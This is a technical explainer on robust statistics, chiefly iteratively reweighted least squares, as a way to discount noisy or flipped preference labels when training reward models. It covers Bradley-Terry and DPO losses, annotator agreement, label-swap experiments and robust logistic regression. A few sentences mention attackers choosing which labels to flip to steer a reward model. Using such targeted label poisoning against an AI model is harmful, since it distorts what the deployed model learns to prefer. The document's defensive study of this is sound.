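# Iteratively reweighted least squares as a way to discount suspicious preference labels in reward modelling

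## What does a reward model learn from, and how bad are the labels?

A reward model scores an AI system's answers by how much people would probably like them. It learns from comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a label that records which answer an annotator preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, so errors in the labels can carry through to the finished system.

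Statisticians often handle bad data in ordinary regression with iteratively reweighted least squares (IRLS), a loop that fits a model, gives less weight to the observations that fit badly, and refits. Whether IRLS can also find and discount bad preference labels depends on what those labels look like and how a reward model uses them.

### How choices become scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail how OpenAI collected preference labels for its InstructGPT project. About 40 contractors, who had passed a screening test, ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers yields $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. Many of these comparisons share answers, so one badly misplaced answer in a ranking of nine can put eight wrong comparisons into the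 data. More recent projects often ask several people to judge a single pair. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an Nvidia dataset in which three to five annotators judged each pair independently, on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better" in either direction, and justified their choice in a sentence or two.

To turn choices into scores one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance of preferring one answer is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ for the answer labelled better and $y_l$ for the other. Then

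$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad m = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l).$$

The margin $m$ is the log odds the model assigns to the label, and it is negative when the model scores the rejected response higher. Predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them. Training minimises the logistic loss, $-\log \sigma(m)$, averaged over all comparisons. The residual of a comparison is $1-\sigma(m)$, or one minus the probability the model assigns to the label.

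Suppose the model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 0.5, and the annotator chose A. The margin is 1.5, the model gives the label a probability of 0.82, the loss is 0.20 and the residual is 0.18. If the annotator had chosen B, the margin would be −1.5, the probability 0.18, the loss 1.70 and the residual 0.82. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is minus the residual, so the residual measures how strongly each comparison affects the scores in training. The label that disagrees with the model has about four and a half times the effect of the label that agrees with it. Ordinary training therefore gives more influence to labels that fit badly, and discounting by residual would reduce that influence.

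### The same loss without a reward model

Many experiments on bad labels use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons with no separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the standard RLHF objective, which rewards high scores and penalises drift from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They showed that the best language model $\pi$ for a given reward determines that reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison both answers share the prompt, so the term cancels and leaves the margin

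$$m = \beta\,\bigl[d(y_w) - d(y_l)\bigr], \qquad d(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $d(y)$ is how far the language model has raised the log-probability of answer $y$ above the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. DPO puts this margin into the same loss, $-\log\sigma(m)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a language model that has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowered that of the other by 10 has a margin of 1.5, and the loss and residual come out just as in the example above.

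A flipped label, meaning one that records the opposite of the true preference, therefore affects the DPO and reward-modelling losses in the same way, so results on one are relevant to the other to the extent that they depend on the loss. Results may differ for other reasons, since a DPO score depends on the probability of every word in the answer. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the residual factor, which gives badly fitted comparisons more weight, from the DPO update, the language model could degenerate. That extra weight is therefore useful to some extent, which matters for any plan to discount labels.

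### Five sources of odd labels

A label can contradict a sensible score for different reasons. The simplest is a slip, where the annotator prefers A but clicks B. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which people compared short video clips of a system's behaviour, allows for slips by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Half of those random answers are right by chance, so this implies that about 5% of labels are wrong even when the choice is obvious. The plain Bradley-Terry model includes no such constant error rate, and at a margin of 5 it puts the chance of a contrary label at 0.7%.

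Close calls need no such correction, because the Bradley-Terry model already accounts for them. If the true margin is 0.2, then 45% of annotators should pick the lower-scoring answer, and discarding their labels would lose the information that the two answers are almost equally good. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gave an early report that labelers who understood the task the same way and tried to be consistent still disagreed a lot about similar outputs. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, simulates the two kinds of error separately. One parameter controls how strongly an annotator's choices depend on the reward gap, and another sets a fixed probability of flipping the finished label.

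Inattention is another source of bad labels. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read the answers they were judging. They did not always finish a response, and they re-read the one they chose more than the one they rejected. Reading less did not go with more disagreement in that dataset, so an unfinished answer is weak evidence of a bad label. Not reading at all is a more serious problem, and quality checks aim to catch it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged answers to their own ChatGPT queries, and the researchers discarded 151 of 972 judgments for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. An annotator who guesses at random agrees with the true preference half the time, so half of these worthless labels look correct.

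Real differences in taste produce labels that seem odd only to people with other tastes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual annotations behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and found that annotators diverged on over 30% of examples. When they sorted a sample of these by cause, verbosity figured in 38% and 44% of cases respectively, while outright errors in the answers, which some annotators miss or forgive, figured in 14% and 24%. (A case can have several causes.) Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide variation within every country in the values people preferred an answer to express. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement from lapses and unclear guidelines as noise and disagreement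 from beliefs and experience as signal, a distinction that most researchers in this area now want to make. Whether weights computed from residuals can distinguish the two is a separate problem.

There is less evidence of malice. Futurism, citing internal documents that Inc. obtained, reported that between March 2023 and April 2024 contractors flooded a Scale AI programme for training Google's systems with gibberish, false information and text from GPT models, and that many still got paid. These contractors acted in bad faith to make money, and the report is not specifically about preference labels. An attacker trying to steer the reward model in a particular direction would instead choose which labels to flip.

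### How often annotators agree

The older agreement figures are a little above 70%. Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement among the labelers who produced their training data, and 77.3% among a second group who had not taken the screening test. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), agreement averaged 73%, ranging from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Taking the most common label from three people tripled the work but raised agreement with the researchers only from 72% to 77%.

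Agreement in newer collections is not clearly outside that range. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, experts in the relevant occupation averaged over an hour per comparison and agreed with one another 71% of the time. Agreement among human annotators in *TaP* (2025) was close to 80% on 300 samples. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators who judged 120 pairs reached only a moderate Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a decisive choice. When two annotators both picked a side, they usually picked the same one.

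People do not always agree with themselves either. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged 75 of their pairs again after three days. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time, with 73.9% for choices they had first called "much better" and 58.6% for "slightly better". The sample is small, and a switch to "about the same" counted as inconsistent, but the lower consistency for "slightly better" choices is what one would expect if close calls cause much of the disagreement.

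Published datasets can look far cleaner than this. Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance, of 0.890 after keeping the three annotations that agreed most on each pair and dropping pairs where even those three differed widely. The earlier *HelpSteer2* (2024) reached 0.706 for helpfulness scores after similar filtering, which included removing annotators who often disagreed with others. Zhang and colleagues report in *Diverging Preferences* that the preferences in that dataset have a kappa of 0.389 when all the annotations are restored. Much of the agreement comes from filtering, which cannot distinguish mistakes from unusual preferences.

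If two annotators share one true preference and each misreports it independently with probability $e$, they agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. Agreement of 73% therefore implies an error rate of $e \approx 16\%$. This is an upper estimate because it counts every difference in taste as a mistake. It falls within the 12% to 37% range that *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) cites from an earlier study of human feedback in reinforcement learning.

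Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some annotators answer without having a preference, and they used inconsistency to find such annotators in two datasets. Filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This suggests that inconsistency isn't only random noise around a shared view, because removing such noise should mostly have left the majorities unchanged.

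### Swapped labels that people and metrics miss

Most of these figures concern labels as annotators gave them, but Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people would notice if their labels were changed afterwards. The design comes from psychology, where experimenters secretly swap a person's choice. Failure to notice the swap is called choice blindness. Fifty online participants each judged 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. On four trials per participant, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice.

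Participants caught 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 91%. In 21% of the swaps, their written justification drew on the answer they had rejected. In another 34.5%, it drew on the answer they had chosen, but they didn't complain about the page. The experiment shows that asking annotators to explain their choices is a poor check on whether the database recorded them correctly. The 91% is not an error rate for labels, because participants made the original choices themselves. The page also showed only one answer, so they couldn't compare it with the other.

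Wu then trained reward models on all 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF, after swapping a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels. One model was DeBERTa-v3-base, with 86 million parameters, and the other Gemma-2-2B, with 2 billion. On a fitted curve, the average margin on untouched test comparisons fell to half at 16.3% swapped labels for DeBERTa and at 32.6% for Gemma. Pairwise accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the model scores the labelled answer higher, moved much less. For DeBERTa the figures were:

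| Labels swapped | Fall in pairwise accuracy | Test comparisons ordered differently from the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

Accuracy looks only at the sign of the margin, and random swaps shrink margins without, in the ideal case, turning any of them round. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels flip at random, a true preference probability $p$ becomes $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p$, which stays above one half whenever $p$ does and $\varepsilon$ is below 50%. Take a comparison with a margin of 4, or $p = 0.98$. With 10% of labels flipped, the best-fitting probability is 0.89 and the margin about 2. Half the margin has gone and the accuracy is untouched. (Real networks do not follow this arithmetic exactly. It implies that the average margin should halve by 25% at the latest, and Gemma took longer.)

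In the table, the model trained with 10% swapped labels reordered 11.3% of test comparisons, but its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, which means that about 6.1% of comparisons went from right to wrong and about 5.2% went from wrong to right. The fall in accuracy reflects only the net change. Two models trained on clean labels with different random seeds would probably also order some comparisons differently, so the swapped labels probably didn't cause all of the reordering.

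The test labels are noisy too. If a share $e$ of them are wrong at random, the measured loss of accuracy is the true loss multiplied by $1-2e$. Wu notes that researchers agreed with HH-RLHF's annotators about 63% of the time and infers baseline noise of 10% to 15%. The formula used above would put the noise nearer 25%, in which case the measured loss is about half the true loss.

The paper describes accuracy as "virtually unchanged", which fits the result with 10% of labels swapped better than the result with 30%. At 30%, the model had lost about a quarter of its lead over guessing, which a careful team would notice if it had a clean model to compare with. Smaller margins between scores are harmless in themselves. Halving every score preserves every ranking and has the same effect in the RLHF objective as doubling the penalty for drift, which a developer can correct by tuning the penalty.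 The harm comes from comparisons that change order and from the features the model relies on instead. As the share of swapped labels rose from 0% to 30%, the correlation between an answer's score and its length rose from 0.16 to 0.29.

Some of this carried over when the reward models were used to pick answers. Wu generated 64 candidates for each of 200 prompts, took the one each reward model scored highest, and scored it again with the model trained on unswapped labels. The gain over a random pick shrank as corruption rose and vanished at 50%, while every corrupted model's own scores kept rising with the number of candidates. The model used for the final scoring was itself one of the reward models, which favours the clean condition, and a full reinforcement learning run might give different results.

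The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of comparisons with the largest margins left most of the signal intact in both models. Swapping the 30% with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it, and in DeBERTa reordered 40% of test comparisons, almost as many as swapping half of all labels at random. A flipped label on a small-margin comparison leaves a residual of about one half, nearly the same as a correct label would.

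## How does iteratively reweighted least squares treat an outlier?

In ordinary regression, a residual is the observed value minus the fitted one, and it can be any size. A gross error can therefore stand out far more than a flipped preference label, whose residual never exceeds one.

### Why one wild value moves a least-squares fit

Someone records the numbers 2, 3, 3, 4 and 20, but mistypes the last one. The simplest regression fits a single constant $\mu$ to all five. The least-squares estimate is the $\mu$ that minimises $\sum_i (y_i-\mu)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sum_i (y_i-\mu)=0$, so the positive and negative residuals must cancel. The solution is the mean, 6.4, which is larger than four of the five numbers.

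Each observation pulls on the fit in proportion to its residual, without limit. If the typist had entered 1,000 instead of 20, the mean would be 202.4, but the median would still be 3.

With predictors, the fitted value for observation $i$ is $x_i^\top\beta$, where $x_i$ is the vector of its features and $\beta$ is the vector of coefficients. The balance condition becomes $\sum_i r_i x_i = 0$, where $r_i$ is the residual. Each observation's pull on the fit therefore depends on its features as well as its residual, which causes a problem discussed later.

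### From a loss to a weight

Peter Huber proposed a remedy in 1964, which Fox and Weisberg (2018), in *Robust Regression in R*, explain for the linear model. An M-estimator (the M stands for maximum likelihood, which it generalises) replaces the square with a function $\rho$ that grows more slowly, and minimises

$$\sum_i \rho\!\left(\frac{r_i}{s}\right),$$

where $s$ is a measure of the typical size of the residuals. The derivative $\psi=\rho'$ is the influence function, which gives the pull of an observation as a function of its scaled residual $u=r/s$. For least squares, with $\rho(u)=u^2/2$, the pull is simply $u$. A robust choice of $\rho$ keeps $\psi$ bounded.

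At the minimum, $\sum_i \psi(r_i/s)\,x_i=0$. Now define the weight function $w(u)=\psi(u)/u$. The condition turns into $\sum_i w_i r_i x_i=0$, which is exactly the condition for a least-squares fit in which observation $i$ has weight $w_i$. Standard software solves that problem in one step, except that the weights depend on residuals and the residuals depend on the fit. The way round this is to alternate:

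1. Compute an initial fit.
2. Compute the residuals and a robust scale $s$.
3. Give each observation the weight $w(r_i/s)$.
4. Refit by weighted least squares, $\beta = (X^\top W X)^{-1}X^\top W y$, where $X$ holds the features and the diagonal matrix $W$ the weights.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the coefficients, or the total loss, stop changing by more than a small tolerance.

Some versions compute the scale once and then keep it fixed. *Robust Nonlinear Regression Using the Dogleg Algorithm*, a working paper from the 1970s, credits the use of iteratively reweighted least squares for robust linear regression to a paper by Andrews and to Beaton and Tukey (1974), in *The Fitting of Power Series, Meaning Polynomials, Illustrated on Band-Spectroscopic Data*. Holland and Welsch then reviewed computing methods for robust regression, focusing on this method, in *Robust Regression Using Iteratively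 Reweighted Least-Squares* (1977). Coleman, Holland and colleagues supplied early software with eight weight functions and a choice of two initial fits in *A System of Subroutines For Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares Computations*.

### Huber and bisquare weights

Two weight functions account for much of the practice. Huber's is

$$w(u)=\begin{cases}1 & |u|\le k\\ k/|u| & |u|>k\end{cases}\qquad\text{with } k=1.345,$$

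and Tukey's bisquare, also known as the biweight, is

$$w(u)=\begin{cases}\left[1-(u/k)^2\right]^2 & |u|\le k\\ 0 & |u|>k\end{cases}\qquad\text{with } k=4.685.$$

Fox and Weisberg report that, with these constants, both estimators are 95% efficient when the errors are normal, so they need about 5% more observations than least squares for the same precision. Smaller constants give more protection against outliers but reduce efficiency when the errors are normal.

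The weights look similar for moderate residuals, but the pulls (weight times scaled residual) differ a great deal for large ones:

| Scaled residual | Huber weight | Huber pull | Bisquare weight | Bisquare pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.35 | 0.67 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 1.35 | 0.35 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 1.35 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 1.35 | 0 | 0 |

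For large residuals, Huber's weight is inversely proportional to the residual's size, so an observation's pull on the fit levels off but never falls. The bisquare is redescending, meaning that its pull peaks at a residual of about 2.1 scale units and then falls to zero at 4.685.

Statisticians disagree about whether the bisquare is the best redescending function. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, complains that it descends too steeply, though he concedes that users may never notice. He suspects that it became popular because it looks smoother and simpler than its rivals. Centofanti, Hubert and Rousseeuw (2026), in *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference*, prefer a function that keeps the weight at exactly 1 up to 1.5 scale units and brings it to zero at 4, because the bisquare slightly downweights every observation that does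 not fit perfectly.

### The scale has to be robust too

Whether a residual of 17 is large depends on the scale $s$. The standard deviation is a bad choice for $s$ because outliers inflate it. The usual replacement is the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the values' distances from their own median, multiplied by 1.4826 to match the standard deviation for normal data. In the sample above, the distances from the median are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 17. Their median is 1, so $s=1.4826$, compared with a standard deviation of 7.64.

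*Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) describes the loop for a single constant, which starts at the median and uses an initial robust scale. With the MAD held fixed at 1.4826, Huber's function gives full weight to residuals up to $1.345\times1.4826=1.99$, and the bisquare gives zero weight to residuals above $4.685\times1.4826=6.95$. The passes go as follows.

| Weight function | Pass | Estimate before | Weight on 2 | Weight on each 3 | Weight on 4 | Weight on 20 | Estimate after |
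|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber | 1 | 3.000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.117 | 3.484 |
| Huber | 2 | 3.484 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.121 | 3.498 |
| Huber | 3 | 3.498 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.121 | 3.499 |
| Bisquare | 1 | 3.000 | 0.959 | 1 | 0.959 | 0 | 3.000 |

The Huber fit settles near 3.50. The outlier has lost 88% of its weight, but its residual is 16.5, so its upward pull (weight times residual) is still 1.99. The other four numbers balance this pull because they are, on average, half a unit below the estimate. Replacing 20 with 1,000 would leave the estimate at 3.50, since the pull has already reached its limit. The bisquare gives the outlier zero weight in the first pass. The remaining numbers are symmetric around 3, so the estimate stays at 3 after that.

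These answers depend on how the scale is estimated. If the loop recomputes it from the residuals at every pass, the Huber fit ends at 3.33 instead of 3.50. Using the standard deviation instead of the MAD gives a much worse result, because the outlier inflates the scale and even a redescending weight function then does little to discount it. The bisquare cutoff rises from 6.95 to 35.8, the outlier keeps about 70% of its weight, and the fit settles at 5.56.

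### When the starting point decides the answer

Huber's loss is convex, meaning that it has a single valley. The solution is therefore unique, according to *M Estimation* in the manual for the statistics package SAS. If the Huber loop starts at 20 instead of 3, it moves to 14.6 after one pass and eventually reaches the same 3.50.

The bisquare loss flattens out for large residuals, so the total loss can have several local minima. If the loop starts at 20 with the same scale, the outlier has a residual of zero and gets full weight, while the four good numbers lie beyond the cutoff and get zero weight. The weighted mean is then 20, so the loop stops at once. The total loss at 20 is about 3.6 times the total loss at 3, but the loop never compares the two. If the loop starts at 12, all five numbers are more than 6.95 away, so every weight is zero and the weighted mean is undefined.

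What the loop does guarantee is that it never makes the loss worse. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing Robust M-Estimators with Certifiable Factor Graph Optimization*, explain this by treating the weights as unknowns alongside the fit and minimising

$$\sum_i \left[w_i r_i^2 + \Phi(w_i)\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is a penalty for discounting an observation. (Without it, the cheapest solution would be to give everything a weight of zero.) For a given fit, the best weights are the ones the weight function supplies. For given weights, the best fit is the weighted least-squares fit. Neither step can raise the total, so the loss falls or stays level at every pass, as long as the scale stays fixed. But a loop that only goes downhill ends in whichever valley it started in, and Xu and colleagues describe IRLS with redescending losses as highly sensitive to its starting point.

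Two papers have narrowed this gap a little. Mukhoty, Gopakumar and colleagues (2020), in *Globally-convergent Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares for Robust Regression Problems*, gave the first guarantees that IRLS can recover the true regression without a careful start, but only for a modified version of the basic routine. *Global Convergence of Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares for Robust Subspace Recovery* (2025) proves a global result for another non-convex task, finding a low-dimensional subspace in data with outliers. Most earlier global proofs relied on convexity. None of these results covers the plain bisquare loop started from an arbitrary fit.

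In practice, people choose the starting point carefully or approach the redescending loss gradually. O'Leary (1990), in *Robust Regression Computation Using Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares*, began with a very large cutoff, so the first step was effectively ordinary least squares, and lowered the cutoff to its intended value over four steps. Xu and colleagues use a more systematic version called graduated non-convexity, which starts from a convex loss and gradually deforms it into the redescending one. Gradual tightening avoids some poor local minima, but it still begins from a fit that every observation influences, so it helps less when outliers dominate that fit.

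### Breakdown and leverage

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest fraction of the data that must be replaced with arbitrary values to move the estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean it is $1/n$, since replacing one observation is enough. For the median it is about one half, and no sensible estimator does better, because beyond that point nothing distinguishes the good data from the bad. Huber's estimator matches the median when it fits a single constant. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved a breakdown point of one half for every M-estimator of a single constant whose influence function is bounded and never decreases.

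In regression this protection disappears. Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, points out that the breakdown point of Huber's estimator falls to zero there, the same as for least squares, because a single observation with extreme features can still carry the fit away. Leverage is the power of an observation to move the fit because its features are unusual, whatever its label. For a straight line through $n$ points, the leverage of point $i$ is

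$$h_i=\frac1n+\frac{(x_i-\bar x)^2}{\sum_j (x_j-\bar x)^2}.$$

Put five points exactly on the line $y=x$, at (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 5), and add a bad one at (20, 0). From the line through the good points, the bad one is 20 units too low. Its leverage is 0.967, and in least squares a point with leverage $h$ keeps only a fraction $1-h$ of the gap between itself and the line through the others. The fitted line therefore tips over to a slope of −0.13, and the bad point ends up with a residual of −0.66. Only one of the good points has a smaller one:

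| Point | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 3) | (4, 4) | (5, 5) | (20, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual from the least-squares line | −2.13 | −1.00 | 0.13 | 1.26 | 2.39 | −0.66 |
| Huber weight in the first pass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Bisquare weight in the first pass | 0.86 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

IRLS started from this line discounts the wrong points. Huber weights and the redescending bisquare weights both give the bad point more weight than (5, 5), and the slope is still −0.13 when they converge. A start near $y=x$ would have left the bad point with a residual of about −20, making it easy to identify as an outlier. The choice of start is easy to overlook because software usually sets it by default. SAS's *The ROBUSTREG Procedure* documents a default that pairs bisquare weights with an unweighted least-squares start, the combination that fails in this example.

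High leverage is harmless when the observation is correct. A point at (20, 20) would have the same leverage as (20, 0) and would determine the slope more accurately than any other point. Discarding every point with unusual features would therefore remove some of the most informative data, though it would also block a route that an attacker might use.

Rousseeuw ran a larger version of this test with 30 good points scattered around the line $y=x+2$ and 20 bad ones in a cluster near (7, 2). Least squares gave a slope of −0.47. Huber's estimator gave almost the same line, and so did two generalised M-estimators, which discount unusual features as well as large residuals. Generalised M-estimators of that time could withstand at most a fraction $1/(p+1)$ of bad data, where $p$ is the number of coefficients. This limit is a third for a straight line, which is below the 40% in this test, and 0.1%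 for a model with 999 coefficients.

Rousseeuw's own method chooses the line that minimises the median of the squared residuals instead of their sum. In the same test it found a slope of 0.97 and an intercept of 2.09, and moving the bad cluster further away did not change the estimates. Its breakdown point is close to one half. The method is less precise than least squares because its error shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for least squares. A related method, least trimmed squares, minimises the sum of the smallest squared residuals, typically a little more than half of them.

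These methods are most useful as initial fits for IRLS. Fox and Weisberg describe the MM-estimator, which takes its starting coefficients and scale from a high-breakdown fit and then applies M-estimation, usually with bisquare weights. It keeps the high breakdown point and recovers most of the lost precision.

Some of the field's founders thought this line of work went too far. Huber wrote in 2002 that uncritically insisting on a breakdown point near 50% is just as foolish as uncritically using a method whose breakdown point is below 5%. Fox and Weisberg advise against estimates with very high breakdown points unless one trusts the form of the model. If the true relationship is a curve, a method built to ignore nearly half the data may fit a straight line to one stretch of the curve and treat the rest as outliers, which hides that the model is wrong.

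### Masking and swamping

In the six-point example, the bad observation looked ordinary, which statisticians call masking, and a good one looked suspicious, which they call swamping. Both happen because the residuals come from a fit that the bad data helped determine.

Masking can happen even without predictors. A common rule flags any value more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. In the sample 2, 3, 3, 4, 20, the last number is only 1.78 standard deviations away, because it raises the mean and inflates the standard deviation. No value in a sample of $n$ can be more than $(n-1)/\sqrt n$ standard deviations from the mean, which is 1.79 for five values, so the rule could never flag anything here. The same number is 11.5 MADs from the median, with the MAD scaled by the usual factor of 1.4826.

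Centofanti and colleagues demonstrate both effects in a simulated regression with 200 observations, 20 of them outliers. They flagged an observation when its residuals exceeded a cutoff that 99% of clean observations should stay below. After a least-squares fit, the test missed several outliers and flagged many clean observations. After their robust fit, it flagged all 20 outliers and almost no clean observations. The test used the true size of the errors instead of an estimate, so least squares failed because of the distorted fit alone, not an inflated scale.

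The two effects can set in suddenly as the number of outliers grows. O'Leary simulated regressions with 100 observations and 20 coefficients. One of the weightings tested ignores every residual beyond a fixed cutoff. Its outlier count was 10 when there were 10 outliers and still 10 when there were 20, so at least half of the 20 were missed. When there were 30, the count was between 88 and 90, so it included at least 58 good observations.

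Even when only one residual stands out, that observation may not be an outlier. Rousseeuw used 20 measurements of wood samples, fitted a model with six coefficients, and replaced four of the measurements with moderate outliers. After a least-squares fit, only one observation stood out, and it was not one of the four. All four stood out in the residuals from a least median of squares fit.

Even in a good fit, a large residual shows only that a point disagrees with the majority. Rousseeuw and Hubert give the example of 47 stars in a cluster, with measured temperatures and brightnesses. Most lie on a rising band, but four giant stars have enough leverage to give the least-squares line a downward slope, and their residuals from that line are no larger than those of some ordinary stars. Least trimmed squares follows the band and leaves the giants far from the line. Their measurements are correct,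 but giants belong to a different population.

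## What changes when each observation is a choice between two answers?

A preference label records only which answer the annotator picked. Its residual, $1-\sigma(m)$, is at most 1, so a flipped label cannot stand out the way the mistyped 20 did among the threes. The reweighting loop still works on preference labels, but it needs a different fitting step and different weight functions.

### The weights already inside logistic regression

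Suppose the reward is a linear function of an answer's features, and let $x_i$ be the features of the answer labelled better minus those of the other. The margin is then $m_i=x_i^\top\beta$, and training the reward model amounts to logistic regression on these differences. Statistical software usually fits logistic regression with an algorithm that is also called IRLS. This causes confusion, because the weights in that algorithm do not protect against bad labels.

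Write $p_i=\sigma(m_i)$ for the probability of the label. The best fit satisfies $\sum_i(1-p_i)x_i=0$, the same balance condition as in least squares with the new residual in place of the old. No formula solves it directly. The software therefore uses Newton's method, which approximates the loss by a quadratic around the current fit, minimises that, and repeats. The curvature of the logistic loss is $p_i(1-p_i)$, and each step turns out to be a weighted least-squares fit:

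$$\beta_{\text{new}}=(X^\top WX)^{-1}X^\top Wz,\qquad W_{ii}=p_i(1-p_i),\qquad z_i=m_i+\frac{1-p_i}{p_i(1-p_i)}=m_i+\frac{1}{p_i}.$$

The target $z_i$ is artificial, and statisticians call its distance from the current margin, $1/p_i$, the working residual.

| Margin | Probability of the label | Weight $p(1-p)$ | Working residual | Weight × working residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
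| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.045 | 21.1 | 0.95 |

A label at a margin of −3 gets a weight of 0.045, but this does not discount it, because its working residual is 21 and the product of the two is 0.95, the full residual. A label that agrees with the model at a margin of 3 gets the same weight, because the weight depends only on how fast the predicted probability changes with the margin, not on whether the label looks wrong. The weight cancels from the balance condition, so the algorithm ends at the ordinary maximum-likelihood fit, which is equally sensitive to flipped labels however it is computed.

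A robust fit needs a second weight $w_i$ that does not cancel out of the balance condition, which becomes $\sum_i w_i(1-p_i)x_i=0$. The Newton step uses the product of the two weights. Developers train neural reward models by gradient descent instead, where $w_i$ multiplies each comparison's contribution to the gradient.

### A bounded pull that is still too strong

The logistic loss already limits how hard a label can pull on the margin, where pull means the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the margin. A flipped label's pull is 0.95 at a margin of −3 and nearly 1 at −30, and it never exceeds 1. Least squares needs Huber's function to level off in this way. This might suggest that reward models are robust to begin with.

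*A new robust approach for the polytomous logistic regression model* (2024), which treats the version with several categories, notes that a mislabelled observation has bounded influence on the maximum-likelihood fit, but that the fit is well known not to be robust to such errors. Both can be true because the labels that agree with the model have less effect as it grows more confident. At a margin of $m$ in favour of one answer, a label for that answer contributes a gradient of size $1-\sigma(m)$, and a label against it contributes an opposing gradient of size $\sigma(m)$, which is $e^m$ times as large. At $m=3$, one contrary label offsets about 20 agreeing ones. That is why flipping 10% of labels was enough to halve a margin of 4 in the earlier example.

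The limit of 1 also applies only to the residual, while an observation's full contribution is the residual times $x_i$, which has no limit. A pair of answers that differ in an unusual way therefore has high leverage, as the point at 20 did on the straight line.

### Robust logistic regression before reward models

Statisticians worked on both problems long before reward modelling. Pregibon proposed a robust logistic regression in 1982, and *Penalized robust estimators in logistic regression with applications to sparse models* (2019) describes how later authors corrected its flaws. The approach replaces each label's loss $\ell=-\log\sigma(m)$ with $\rho(\ell)$, where $\rho$ grows more slowly than $\ell$, much as Huber had done with squared residuals.

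When observations are choices, discounting the labels that fit worst can make the model overconfident, a problem that ordinary regression with symmetric errors does not have. Take $\rho(\ell)=1-e^{-\ell}$, which turns the loss into the residual, $1-\sigma(m)$. If 90% of annotators prefer answer A, and $\sigma$ is the model's probability that A is preferred, the average loss is $0.9(1-\sigma)+0.1\sigma=0.9-0.8\sigma$. This is lowest at $\sigma=1$, so the fitted model treats the preference as certain. The robust loss has discounted the 10% of annotators who chose B, even though their choices were not errors and were the evidence that the preference is 90% rather than 100%.

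Bianco and Yohai added a correction in 1996 that removes this bias. *Robust estimation for functional logistic regression models* (2023) describes their estimators as consistent, meaning they converge on the right coefficients when the labels follow the logistic model. In the example, the correction subtracts $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$ and leaves the squared residual, $(1-\sigma(m))^2$. Its average, $0.9(1-\sigma)^2+0.1\sigma^2$, is lowest at the correct value, $\sigma=0.9$. The pull of a label under this loss is its ordinary residual times $2p(1-p)$. Here the factor $p(1-p)$ does discount outliers, because no working residual cancels it. A label at a margin of −3 keeps 9% of its usual pull, and the loss is redescending.

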